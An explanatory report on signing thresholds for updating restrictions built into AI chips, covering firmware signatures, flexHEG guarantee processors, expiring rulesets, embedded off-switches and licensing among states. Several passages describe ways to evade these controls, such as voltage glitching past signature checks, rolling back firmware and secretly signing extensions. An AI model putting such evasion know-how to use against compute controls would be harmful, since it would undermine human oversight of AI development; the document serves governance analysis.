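# Different signing thresholds for tightening and loosening restrictions on AI chips

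## How signed updates control an AI chip, and what a threshold decides

AI chips are processors that carry out the very large calculations needed to train and run AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the US company NVIDIA. Researchers have proposed building rules into such chips, for example a cap on the size of a training run, so that the chip itself blocks forbidden computations. Because AI changes quickly, the rules would need updating, and somebody would have to authorise each update. One option is to give that power to a group of states, companies or other bodies. Each of these key holders would keep a secret cryptographic key, and a chip would accept an update only if enough of them had signed it.

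The group could require the same number of signatures for every update. It could also require fewer signatures to tighten restrictions than to loosen them, or the reverse, and set a third number for urgent security repairs. No AI chip known to be in use takes its rules from such a group, so the evidence consists of written designs, unequal thresholds used in other fields, and arithmetic.

### Firmware and digital signatures

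Firmware is the low-level code that operates a device's parts. An AI chip usually has several components, each with its own firmware (Petrie and Aarne 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). Anyone who runs a computer can replace its ordinary software, but firmware is harder to replace because the chip can check who approved it before running it.

The check uses a digital signature. A signer has two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may know. To sign an update, the signer computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and combines it with the private key. The chip computes the hash of the file it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches that hash. The test fails if anyone has altered the file or signed it with a different key. Engineers call it secure boot when a chip runs only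 firmware that passes this test.

The chip also needs a reliable way to recognise the right public key. NVIDIA stores a hash of the key in fuses on its BlueField network processors. Start-up code that nobody can modify checks the key supplied with the firmware against that hash.

The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how Hopper and Blackwell, two generations of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, start up. When the power comes on, a small security processor starts from read-only memory inside the GPU. The host computer waits for it to finish starting, then sends it the location of the next piece of firmware, along with a hash, a public key and a signature. The security processor verifies the signature and starts the firmware only if that check succeeds. That firmware then authenticates and launches the main program that manages the GPU.

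Some devices add rollback protection. They keep a version number in secure memory and run only firmware with a higher one. Without this protection, an owner who disliked a new restriction could reinstall the previous firmware, which still carries a valid signature. Some updates are already one-way. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* rules out a return to version 1.7.1 or earlier for users of its Secure AI feature who have installed version 1.8.0 or later on Hopper server boards. To lift a restriction on a device with rollback protection, a group of key holders can't simply withdraw it, but has to issue a new release with a higher version number and collect the signatures for it.

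Secure boot can fail. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which someone with physical access to an unprotected chip disturbs its voltage at the exact moment it checks the signature, so that it accepts firmware nobody approved. The choice of threshold would matter very little on such a chip.

### Who signs today

NVIDIA signs the firmware for its own GPUs. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), a white paper from the company, states that secure boot verifies NVIDIA's signature on the GPU firmware and allows no other firmware to run. This is a 1-of-1 threshold. A regulator who wanted to add a rule to that firmware would need NVIDIA's help, while the signature check doesn't require NVIDIA to get anyone else's approval before it issues an update.

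Some chips already require two signatures, though not to govern AI. NVIDIA's *Authentication and Validation of Binaries*, which covers its automotive platform, describes two pieces of start-up firmware that are signed by both NVIDIA and the equipment maker. The chip checks both signatures. This is a 2-of-2 threshold, so either company can block an update by refusing to sign. The example shows that checking more than one signature is ordinary engineering, but it doesn't show how seven governments would use the same power.

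The Linux kernel documentation also describes a channel for changing GPU settings, such as error correction or confidential computing mode, without a firmware update. If designers put a rule in such a setting, a signing threshold for firmware would not protect it.

NVIDIA's tool for locating chips, Fleet Intelligence, is separate from these controls. NVIDIA announced it in 2025 as an optional service that customers installed themselves and that could not modify a GPU's configuration. At the general release in May 2026, NVIDIA explained that a read-only program on the customer's machines sends power, temperature and fault readings to a cloud service. The service can also check whether a GPU is in an approved state. The GPU supplies signed measurements of itself, and an NVIDIA server compares them with the expected values, daily or on demand. This check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin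 generations but not on Hopper.

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it will require Fleet Intelligence for "neocloud" providers (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the US, so that customers can verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls. The tool then covered just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs, fewer than the several hundred thousand that NVIDIA's own cloud service runs. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* adds that the company has disclosed no specific enforcement procedures or penalties. Companies may still have a commercial incentive to install the tool. A vice president at one NVIDIA partner with customers in Malaysia told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat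 GPU Smuggling*, that his firm would gladly promise to install it if this helped to get approval for GPUs there.

Fleet Intelligence monitors GPUs but does not enforce restrictions on them. When NVIDIA first presented the software, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that the company could not use it to switch off smuggled GPUs it discovered in China. The tool is still relevant to who decides, because within about a year NVIDIA turned an optional service into an obligation for a class of customers. It needed no other key holder's signature to do this, though it acted in the week its chief executive was due to face questions from Congress, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

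### From one signer to several

To replace one signer with a group, designers would give the chip n public keys and a threshold k. Each update then arrives with a set of signatures. The chip checks the signatures and counts how many different keys produced a valid one. If the count reaches k, the chip accepts the update. Otherwise it keeps its current firmware.

A second method uses cryptography to enforce the threshold outside the chip. Each key holder has a share of a single private key, and any k of them can jointly compute one ordinary signature, which the chip checks much as it does today. This requires less of the hardware, but the chip can no longer identify which holders signed, and a group that wanted different thresholds for different updates would need a separate joint key for each threshold.

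If an update needs signatures from five of seven key holders, any five can pass it, and any three can block it by refusing to sign, since only four signers would remain. In general, when k of n holders must sign, blocking takes n − k + 1 refusals. Lowering the threshold to three would therefore raise the number of refusals needed to five, while requiring all seven signatures would let any single holder block an update.

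| Threshold among seven holders | Signatures to pass | Refusals to block |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 of 7 | 7 | 1 |

The chip only counts signatures, so the word "refusal" is slightly misleading. A deliberate veto, a lost key and a ministry that has not yet read the update all have the same effect. With a 5-of-7 threshold, the group can still sign updates when two holders are absent, and a thief would need to steal five keys to forge one.

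### Tightening, loosening and routine patches

Petrie and Aarne allow for the possibility that different types of update might require approval from different parties. Before a group can use that possibility, it needs to say what the types are. Consider a chip whose ruleset, the set of rules in its firmware about which computations it may run, caps any training run at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. (A large run uses thousands of chips, so they would have to exchange trustworthy counts with each other.)

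A tightening update reduces what the chip can run or adds conditions for running it. For example, an update could lower the cap to 10²⁵ operations, or keep the existing cap but require a licence for every run above 10²⁵.

A loosening update does the reverse. It might raise the cap to 10²⁷ operations.

A routine patch repairs a fault or a security hole without changing what the rules permit. Suppose a memory error lets one customer of a cloud provider read another customer's data. The patch fixes the error and leaves the cap at 10²⁶. There is a good case for requiring few signatures for such a patch, since attackers can use the hole while the key holders deliberate. But a low threshold for patches is only safe if nobody can pass off a rule change as a repair. Some updates also permit one thing and bar another, so somebody has to decide which threshold applies to each.

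Suppose tightening a restriction requires signatures from three of seven key holders, and loosening one requires five. Any three holders can then impose a lower cap and block its removal, because the other four are one signature short. These thresholds make restrictions easier to add than to remove.

Suppose there are n key holders, and tightening needs t signatures while loosening needs l. Any group just large enough to tighten can also prevent loosening if t + l is greater than n. In the example, 3 + 5 = 8, which exceeds 7. If loosening needed only four signatures, the sum would be 7, and the four holders outside the group could lift a restriction as soon as the other three imposed it. The three could then impose it again, and the cycle could repeat indefinitely. Equal thresholds of five also meet the condition, but then five holders must sign to impose a restriction, although any three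 can keep it in place by refusing to sign its removal.

Whether a high threshold for loosening is a fault depends on what the restriction is for. A state that gave up large training runs because its rivals did the same will want assurance that four of the seven signers cannot lift the restriction on those rivals next month. A state that regards the restriction as an emergency measure will worry that the same threshold could keep it in place after the emergency ends.

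The thresholds also need protection. Petrie and Aarne note that an update could change the rules for accepting later updates. If three holders could sign such an update, they could lower the loosening threshold from five to three and then loosen any restriction.

### What happens when nobody signs

Signatures make an update acceptable to a chip but do not install it. If the old firmware runs indefinitely, an owner can keep the old cap by ignoring a tightening update, however many key holders have signed it. Designers therefore add a deadline. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a second processor that could block the AI chip unless the owner installs a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months. A simpler version needs only new firmware on existing chips, which would stop working without occasional authorisation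 from the manufacturer or a regulator.

The design must also specify what the chip does when a deadline passes. This default on expiry can reverse the effect of a threshold. The table assumes seven key holders, three of whom refuse to sign anything, and a threshold of five for every signature, including renewals.

| Default on expiry | What the chip does | What the three refusals achieve |
|---|---|---|
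| The chip locks | It stops until five holders sign a renewal | A stop to computing that four holders may oppose |
| The chip keeps its old rules | It continues under the last ruleset it installed | No change in either direction |
| The chip becomes freer | The expired restriction no longer applies | The end of a restriction that four holders may want |

Every row has the same threshold. On the chip that locks unless its licence is renewed, refusing to sign is the strongest restriction available. This undermines some safeguards that seem strong. Suppose the drafters fear abuse and require all seven signatures for any tightening update. If the chip also locks unless five holders renew its licence, three holders can still halt it completely by refusing to sign, without a tightening update.

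Renewals are also hard to place in the three classes. A renewal that arrives the day before expiry doesn't change what the chip can run, but one that arrives the day after unlocks a locked chip, which is loosening by the definition above. If loosening needs more signatures than renewal, a one-day delay could raise the number required. Drafters would have to decide in advance which threshold applies to a late renewal.

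### Too late, or stopped everywhere

The first argument for making restrictions easy to tighten is speed. Petrie and colleagues describe a situation in which further AI progress appears to carry an acute risk of humans losing control of AI systems. States might then want to limit training temporarily. If tightening needs five signatures of seven, three reluctant holders can delay the limit while the dangerous runs continue, and those three may well be the ones who expect to win the race. A later signature cannot undo a finished run, because the model already exists and people may have copied it. Petrie and colleagues concede that such risks were still speculative to varying degrees when they wrote in April 2025. But even a modest probability of a very bad outcome is enough for the argument to carry weight.

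The opposite danger is a compute freeze, in which many chips worldwide stay locked or severely limited because too few key holders will sign a release. In its August 2025 post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA points out that its GPUs are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, and argues that built-in switches create single points of failure and a target for hackers. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in opposing such switches, and a rule for large AI data centres need not cover chips in scanners. But a lock on data-centre chips would also stop any ordinary services that run on them.

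Joint signing answers part of NVIDIA's objection, since neither a thief with one key nor one hostile government can issue a 5-of-7 update. But if the chips lock on expiry, three governments can still freeze them by not signing, perhaps to gain leverage in a dispute unrelated to AI. A default that keeps the old rules would remove that power, though it would also let an owner who ignores a tightening update continue as before, which brings back the first danger.

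## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees: unanimous rule changes, majority extensions

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes the most detailed known scheme for joint signing on AI chips. It sets one threshold for changing the rules and a lower one for prolonging them, which is meant to prevent a compute freeze while also stopping owners from evading new rules. The paper is the last of three reports that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned. Petrie and colleagues wrote the first, an overview, and Petrie and Aarne wrote the second, on the technical options.

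### The guarantee processor

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) is a set of security parts for an AI chip. The main one is the guarantee processor, a small second processor that sits between the AI chip and everything outside it. It can inspect the data and instructions that pass through and stop the chip from working. A sealed enclosure surrounds both processors. If sensors detect a break-in, the device erases its secret keys. A stricter version also blows tiny fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

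An owner could use the guarantee processor only to prove claims to others, such as that no training run exceeded a cap. The processor could also enforce the cap by stopping any run that reaches it. Signing thresholds matter most for enforcement, because whoever can change the enforced rules can stop other people's chips.

The hardware is still a proposal. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) mentions a prototype under construction from off-the-shelf parts, costing less than $5,000 per unit. Its builders did not intend it to meet every security requirement. Building a finished version into the chips would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to change the leading chip designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the older chips stop being useful for the most advanced AI development.

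Two papers from 2026 give similar reasons for caution. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes flexHEG as one layer among several safeguards and points out that older chips would run for years with limited or no guarantees. Even a perfect signing rule would cover only the chips that have the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* includes flexHEG in a survey of ways to check compliance with rules on AI computing, but also quotes an earlier assessment that called hardware-based remote enforcement "highly speculative" and "unproven".

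### Changing the rules and keeping them

The manufacturer loads the public keys of all the key holders into the guarantee processor at the factory. Aarne and Petrie call the key holders "approvers" and expect them to be a small group of major states or blocs. The guarantee processor accepts new rules only if they have all signed. Each update expires after a set time, three months in their example, and the chip then locks unless its owner has installed a newer one. When the key holders can't agree on new rules, a fraction of them, such as a majority, can sign an extension that keeps the current rules in force.

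Suppose seven key holders have signed a ruleset that caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations and expires on 1 June. In May, five of them want to lower the cap to 10²⁵, but two refuse, so the new ruleset fails. Any four can then extend the old ruleset to 1 September, and the chips keep running under the 10²⁶ cap. If only three sign the extension, every chip locks on 1 June.

| Decision among seven key holders | Signatures needed | Refusals that stop it |
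|---|---|---|
| Tighten the rules | 7 | 1 |
| Loosen the rules | 7 | 1 |
| Extend the current rules | 4 | 4 |

The scheme sets a higher threshold for changing a rule than for keeping it, whether the rule is strict or permissive, so it doesn't distinguish tightening from loosening.

In this basic version, a routine patch needs all seven signatures, like any other firmware update, so a single key holder can veto the repair of a security hole. An extension would then prolong the life of the faulty firmware. This is awkward because Aarne and Petrie expect early versions to need frequent repairs. They suggest a lifetime of about a month for the first firmware, so that owners install fixes quickly, and longer lifetimes once the firmware is stable. If AI technology later changes so fast that the rules need frequent revision, the key holders could shorten the lifetimes again.

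### Unanimity and the most reluctant signer

Aarne and Petrie favour unanimity because it makes the system hard to abuse. No group can use the chips to promote its own political goals if every major state has to agree to each new rule. A larger and more varied set of key holders strengthens this protection.

It also makes restrictions slower and rarer. Suppose six of seven governments would accept a lower training cap once they believed that the chance of a catastrophe exceeded 2%, while the seventh would accept it only above 20%. The cap can't be lowered until the seventh government believes the chance exceeds 20%. In Aarne and Petrie's terms, the most risk-tolerant key holder dominates the risk tolerance of the whole system. Adding an eighth government can't reduce the level of perceived risk required, and may raise it.

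"Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" makes this point about new restrictions. When the proposal is to lift a restriction, unanimity lets the most cautious government block it. The rules that chips ship with therefore matter a great deal, since one signer can preserve them for as long as a majority keeps extending them. A government that expects to be in the minority should care more about the first ruleset than about any later one.

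Small states may see little reason to join an agreement that only large states can change. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of smaller states could act together as one key holder. Such a bloc would have a full veto, but its members would first have to agree on their own threshold for using it.

### Making owners install the update

The guarantee processor enforces the expiry date with its own clock, so owners can't ignore a new rule indefinitely. Petrie and Aarne describe a variant in which the chip needs a periodic licence that names the oldest firmware version it may run. In both versions, a longer interval is easier for data-centre operators but delays enforcement. With a three-month interval, an owner could ignore an urgent new limit for up to three months.

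States could avoid forced updates by asking each owner to prove which firmware its chips are running and threatening to retaliate against those who fall behind. Aarne and Petrie find loopholes in this arrangement whether or not the chips have rollback protection, which stops them from returning to old firmware. Without rollback protection, an owner can install the new rules, prove it has done so, and then quietly go back. Rollback protection prevents this, but a state can delay its own installation until its rivals have updated, and is then the only one still able to break the new rules.

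### Extensions and double signing

Extensions limit the power that expiry dates give each key holder. Without them, a single key holder could lock the world's flexHEG chips by refusing every new update until the expiry date. Threatening to do so might be enough to win large concessions. A state that had secretly found a way around the mechanism on its own chips would be especially dangerous, because it could disable everyone else's chips while its own kept working.

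The simplest remedy, letting any one key holder sign an extension, allows a form of cheating. Suppose blocs A, B and C see new evidence of danger and all sign a lower training cap. Bloc A then secretly signs an extension of the old rules and installs it in a few of its data centres. The chips there accept the old ruleset because its signature is valid and it has not expired, and they cannot detect that a stricter one exists.

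A higher threshold for extensions makes this harder but brings back the threat of a lock. The table shows the trade-off for three blocs.

| Signatures needed to extend | Blocs that must collude to prolong old rules secretly | Blocs that can lock all chips by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |

The last two numbers in each row add up to four, or n + 1 for n key holders, so moving the threshold to reduce one danger increases the other. Aarne and Petrie observe that with so few blocs, even a bare majority lets two of them hold the system hostage and make demands of the third. The two blocs would hurt themselves by carrying out the threat, since their own chips would lock too. Aarne and Petrie add that some people might welcome such leverage, for instance to force the others to share the benefits of AI more fairly or accept stricter safety rules.

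Other remedies do not change the signing threshold. A chip with rollback protection could prove remotely which firmware it has loaded. This would reveal an old ruleset on any chip that responds to the check. But a government could smuggle some of its chips to a secret data centre and claim they were lost in transit.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest preventing the second signature. Each key holder's private key would sit inside a guarantee processor, which would give every update and extension a serial number or time stamp, keep a record, and refuse to sign an extension that conflicts with an update it has already signed. They leave the details to further research. Petrie and Aarne explain that anyone can prove a key holder signed an update by showing the signature. Proving that a key holder did not sign one is harder, because it would probably require evidence from every device that contains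 the key, and a single undisclosed copy of the key would defeat the scheme.

### When the cheat has a veto

Extensions don't help with a more worrying case that Aarne and Petrie describe. One state secretly discovers a flaw that quickly frees a very large number of its chips from the rules, while the other states' chips still enforce the old cap. The other states want to loosen their own rules to keep up, but that requires every state's signature, including that of the state that cheated. They can either extend the rules and remain bound by them, or let the rules expire, which would lock their own chips.

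This is a strong argument against requiring unanimity for loosening, and it is based on security rather than commercial freedom. Aarne and Petrie warn that other states might take drastic, destabilising action to prevent such a concentration of power, and that even the possibility could make enforced rulesets unacceptable to important states. A lower threshold for loosening would provide a way out, but it would also let a coalition use a false accusation to lift the restrictions on its own chips. The group would therefore need a way to establish that the cheating had happened.

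Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable. If chips only report what their owners do with them, a state that catches a rival cheating can abandon the limits at once, without anyone's signature. The rival therefore gains less of a lead and has less reason to cheat. But such an agreement can also collapse overnight, because everyone still has large numbers of unrestricted chips.

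### Votes instead of vetoes

In the 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues planned for k of n parties to sign every update. Aarne and Petrie keep this as the main alternative to unanimity. States could have different numbers of votes, and even a large multinational company might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote.

A major state would want enough votes to block a new rule alone. If a rule needs k of n votes, blocking it takes n − k + 1 votes, one more than the n − k that Aarne and Petrie give. For example, if a rule needs 67 of 100 votes, a state with 33 votes leaves the others exactly 67, which is enough to pass the rule, so the state needs 34.

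If a state has no veto, the others could agree on a rule that slows down a type of chip or AI model used mainly in that state, perhaps because of an unrelated political dispute or to force a leading AI developer to share its technology. No clear mechanism can guarantee neutral rules. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to bargain for enough votes to block rule changes, so they concentrate on the version that requires unanimity.

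Their expectation also limits how low the threshold can be. If a change needs 67 of 100 votes, a veto takes 34, so at most two states can have one. If five states each insist on a veto, blocking can take at most 20 votes, so the threshold must be at least 81. Each additional state that insists on a veto raises the minimum threshold closer to unanimity.

However, a supermajority that can overrule a single state could stop that state from concentrating power in its own hands. Aarne and Petrie think states might accept this if they were uncertain enough about which of them would be overruled. That uncertainty seems most likely early on, before anyone has a clear lead in AI.

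Voting also allows different thresholds for different decisions. Petrie and Aarne give the example of requiring a supermajority to update the whole system, but only a smaller majority to change a parameter file within a set range. If the system allowed any training cap between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations, four of seven key holders could move the cap within that range, but setting it to 10²⁴ or adding a new kind of rule might need five or six signatures.

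This proposal comes closest to setting separate thresholds for separate kinds of update, though it sorts updates by scope and not by whether they tighten or loosen restrictions. Raising the cap from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ and lowering it back both need four signatures. A designer could easily set different thresholds for the two, because a chip can compare the old and new caps. Other changes are much harder to classify automatically. The allowed range limits the damage from a small hostile majority, which can lower the cap to 10²⁵ but no further.

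### Updates in minutes, and limits that nobody can undo

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, originated the concept of flexHEG. In *flexHEG*, a talk on 8 February, Dalrymple (2025) set out requirements that differ in several ways from the scheme Aarne and Petrie published two months later. He wanted the rules to be updatable "every 10 minutes maybe", so that governments could use them to respond to an AI catastrophe. The updates could be broadcast and reach the chips through a data diode, a connection that lets data in but not out, so that even isolated data centres would receive them.

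Even if updates can be delivered quickly, seven governments could hardly read, debate and sign a new ruleset in ten minutes. To act that fast, they would need to sign emergency rules in advance or let a smaller group impose them. Either would in effect lower the threshold for tightening during a crisis. Dalrymple's talk doesn't specify how many signatures an emergency update would need.

Dalrymple also wanted the signing rules themselves to be changeable, with "a quorum to change the quorum". One state or a small group could then start the system and bring in others later, without manufacturing new chips. Each new key holder would dilute the founders' power, and whether the founders would accept that depends on politics rather than on the chip's design.

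Owners would be protected too, because the authorities could restrict what a chip runs only through policies they had disclosed, and would have no secret way to shut down a particular user. An update should also be able to restrict all future updates irreversibly, so that governments could credibly promise never to use the mechanism for certain purposes, such as requiring chips to report back to an authority. These limits would make a low threshold less frightening, since even a hostile majority couldn't override them.

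Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple himself, concluded in April 2025 that such limits are most likely infeasible in early versions. Designers would need a formal language for writing rules, with exact definitions of terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch". They would also need a layer beneath the updatable firmware that nobody can ever change, and they would have to get it right the first time. Aarne and Petrie cite a ban on rules that disadvantage particular states as an example of something hard to define precisely. Even if engineers solved these problems, the people with the power to set the rules might decline to limit that power.

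Petrie and colleagues therefore think the best way to protect owners is to use flexHEG mainly for verification, without forced updates. They add the option of binding commitments, in which an owner places its own chips under a ruleset for a fixed period and can't withdraw early. Two rivals could each make the same commitment and verify the other's. Each would renew some time before expiry, so that if one side didn't, the other would have some warning before the commitment lapsed. These commitments don't need a shared signing threshold, because nobody signs rules for anyone else's chips. But they can't bind a state that declines to make one.

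### The ratchet towards permissiveness

Removing forced updates also means that the rules on existing chips can only become more permissive over time. Suppose the key holders publish an update that raises a chip's cap from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations and, a year later, another that lowers it to 10²⁵. An owner who is free to choose will install the first update and ignore the second, even if all seven key holders have signed both.

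Aarne and Petrie call this a ratchet, and note that designers could create it simply by not forcing updates. Letting three of seven signers tighten restrictions but requiring five to loosen them creates the opposite ratchet, towards caution. In the 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues had used "ratchet" for the danger that forced updates might impose increasingly intrusive rules.

Because installing updates is voluntary, the owner of a chip already in use can ignore a tighter rule, so the threshold for tightening hardly matters for that chip. The threshold for loosening still matters fully, because the owner can't install a looser rule that too few key holders have signed.

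The ratchet assures owners that a later update won't make their chips report to an authority or stop running their work. But it also prevents the key holders from responding to new evidence of danger with new restrictions. They also can't force owners to repair the original firmware, even if a flaw in it lets through computations that it should block. An owner might still install a repair that comes bundled with a higher cap, because they want the higher cap. The 2024 report suggests that up-to-date chips could also encourage updates by refusing to work with outdated ones or to send them advanced AI models. Petrie and colleagues were unsure whether that would be enough.

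Aarne and Petrie think the ratchet is often unreasonable, because it would be better to start with permissive rules and add restrictions as evidence accumulates. They describe one situation that might justify it, in which a major incident convinces governments that the risks from AI are real but leaves them very unsure how large those risks are. The governments pause the most advanced AI research and introduce chips that block every computation above a moderate size, then gradually add exceptions for kinds of work they know to be safe. The new chips would go first to data centres that run approved models, and research would move to the new chips later.

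In that situation every later update loosens the restrictions, so owners have a reason to install it without being forced. But as algorithms improve, developers can do more with the same amount of computation. Work below the original size limit could then become dangerous, and a permissive ratchet can't lower the limit. Aarne and Petrie point out that the older chips outside the system would cause the same problem anyway.

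### Embracing the veto, with a floor beneath it

The basic scheme uses extensions to stop one key holder from locking the world's chips. Aarne and Petrie also consider leaving that power in place. AI development could have global and even existential consequences, so arguably it should go ahead only with the consent of all major stakeholders. On this view, a veto over the whole industry is a safeguard, and an expired ruleset correctly indicates that consent has ended.

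The argument is much weaker for chips that run existing services. Aarne and Petrie find the idea most feasible if designers can separate the chips used for AI research and development from those that run finished models, particularly in critical systems. The veto would apply to the research chips. When their other permissions expired, the remaining chips would fall back on a baseline ruleset that still allowed a minimum of computation, but not AI research.

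Petrie and colleagues suggest two kinds of computation for the baseline. A small cluster of chips could run anything, provided that the guarantee processors can confirm its size and that its connection to the outside is too slow for it to join a larger cluster. The baseline could also allow programs that authorities have signed as safe, such as a particular AI model with its safeguards in place or a commonly used scientific simulation. The chips could then keep running a signed model, even on a large cluster, but training a new large model would stop.

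Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights. It limits how far restrictions can be tightened, and no number of signatures can override that limit. If most ordinary work can continue under the baseline, a failed negotiation is far less harmful, and the group may not need extensions. States might also accept k-of-n voting more readily, since a state that dislikes a new ruleset could refuse it and run its chips under the baseline. Major states would still object if relying on the baseline shut them out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

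The baseline's permanence is reassuring but also dangerous. Nobody can reliably force an owner to update the baseline, so a loophole in it may last as long as the chip. An irrevocable approval of an AI model carries a similar risk, because people may not discover how the model can be misused until long after its release. Petrie and Aarne add that it is hard to choose how permissive the baseline should be. A generous baseline leaves little for the rules to govern, while a very strict one is almost the same as having none.

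Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline ruleset to be very difficult to build into early flexHEG chips, though designers could perhaps add it later. The first generation would therefore have no baseline to fall back on. If the key holders failed to agree on new rules, enough of them would have to sign an extension before the deadline to keep the chips running.

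## Chips that stop unless relicensed

An operating licence is a signed message that lets a chip run for a limited time or do a limited amount of work. When the licence runs out, the chip stops until it receives another. Expiring rulesets also lock chips when nobody signs, but they lock every chip at once. With operating licences, the signers can renew some chips' licences and not others.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set number of operations. Once the chip has used them up, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until a "license provider" issues a new licence. There is much less agreement on who that provider should be than on how the licence would work.

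### The embedded off-switch

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building the licence check into the circuits of future AI chips. Each chip would contain thousands of small "security blocks", and each block would control a minor but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data. The blocks would work as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero and refuses to do its part.
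2. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, which the chip's owner will probably pass on to an authoriser.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops again.

The owner can't reuse an old licence, because each one matches a different random number. The chip stops by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in an unknown, shielded location without an internet connection.

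A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would occupy roughly 0.5% of an NVIDIA H100. No chip with these blocks exists yet. Petrie expects designing and manufacturing one to take years, and replacing older chips to take even longer.

In one calculation, a million chips have 1,000 blocks each, and each block needs two licences a day. The authoriser would have to sign two billion licences a day, so computers would do the signing. Officials would decide which chips belong on the approved list.

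### Keys fixed in the circuit

The chip's designers would hardwire the authoriser's public key, or several keys, into the circuit. Petrie prefers this to writing the keys into the chip after manufacture, because it leaves less room for mistakes or deliberate misconfiguration. Hardwiring also makes the choice of signers permanent. Suppose a chip leaves the factory with the keys of five states and a circuit that requires three valid signatures. No later update can add a sixth state, remove a state that has left the agreement or raise the threshold to four. New chips could carry the keys of a new group of signers, but the old chips would accept licences from the original five states for as long as the chips worked.

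Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a stolen key. New signers could join with a new batch. A data centre that bought chips from both batches might then need licences from two groups with different thresholds.

Splitting one private key into shares would partly solve this problem, because the states could later issue new shares to a different group, or for a different threshold, without changing the public key in the circuit. However, the old shares would still work with each other. Any three members of a former 3-of-5 group who kept their shares could go on signing licences, and it would be very hard to prove that every copy of the old shares had been destroyed.

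Fixed keys protect the threshold because no update can lower it, but nobody can repair the circuit with a routine patch either. Petrie acknowledges that faulty blocks could stop legitimate work and expects designers to control this risk with the methods they already use for other parts of a chip.

Petrie's earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), proposes adding licences to existing chips through a firmware update, possibly within a year. This design instead puts the regulator's public key in the firmware, which the manufacturer signs. The signers and the threshold are then easy to change, but only with the manufacturer's help. The manufacturer could also remove every regulator's key and require only its own signature. Petrie thinks chipmakers should probably not decide who gets a licence, since they might want to avoid the bad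 publicity of refusing one, but his firmware design would still give them the technical power to choose who decides.

### Five states and one chip

A licensing threshold is the number of signatures needed to keep a chip running. A state that wants to stop the chip withholds its signature, so a lower threshold makes the chip harder to stop. The table shows this for five states.

| Licensing rule | Signatures that keep a chip running | Refusals that disable it |
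|---|---|---|
| Any one state can license | 1 | 5 |
| A majority must license | 3 | 3 |
| All states must license | 5 | 1 |

Aarne and Petrie suggest the one-signature rule as a protection against abuse. If a licence from any one of several major states is enough, those states can disable somebody's chips only if they all agree. For changes to a shared ruleset, Aarne and Petrie get the same protection by requiring every state's signature. With five states, a licence needs one signature and a rule change needs five, but in both cases all five must agree to a new restriction.

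The drawback is that one state can keep a chip running against the wishes of the other four. If four governments conclude that a company is training a dangerous model, but the fifth hosts the company and wants the model, the fifth can keep renewing the licences.

The one-signature rule also undermines another use of licences that Aarne and Petrie propose, which is to reassure other states about missing chips. If a government that reported chips as missing could prove that those chips would get no more licences, other states would have less reason to fear a secret data centre. But if any one state can license a chip, a government that had hidden the chips could sign for them itself. One-signature licensing therefore works best against thieves and smugglers whom no state is willing to help. That fits the main adversary in Petrie's 2025 design, a well-funded non-state group.

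If all five must sign, each state can disable the others' chips by refusing. Aarne and Petrie discuss this as a way to preserve the balance of power. The veto would be meant to give states that are behind in AI some leverage to make the leaders slow down or share their technology, though they don't expect states to use it regularly. They compare it to a less explosive version of "mutual assured AI malfunction", a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

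A majority rule could be the worst of the three rules for a state with few allies, even though it looks like a compromise. Three states could license their own chips and refuse to license those of the other two. The two couldn't retaliate, because the three wouldn't need their signatures. The three would also keep their own chips running, whereas letting a shared ruleset expire would lock them. Under the all-states rule, a state whose chips were refused could at least refuse to sign for the states that had refused it.

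The majority rule protects better against accidents and theft. If one signature is enough, a thief with a single key can license any number of chips, so Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate. If all five keys are required and fixed in the circuit, losing one key and all its backups would permanently disable every chip. Under a majority rule, a thief needs three keys, and the group can lose two and still issue licences.

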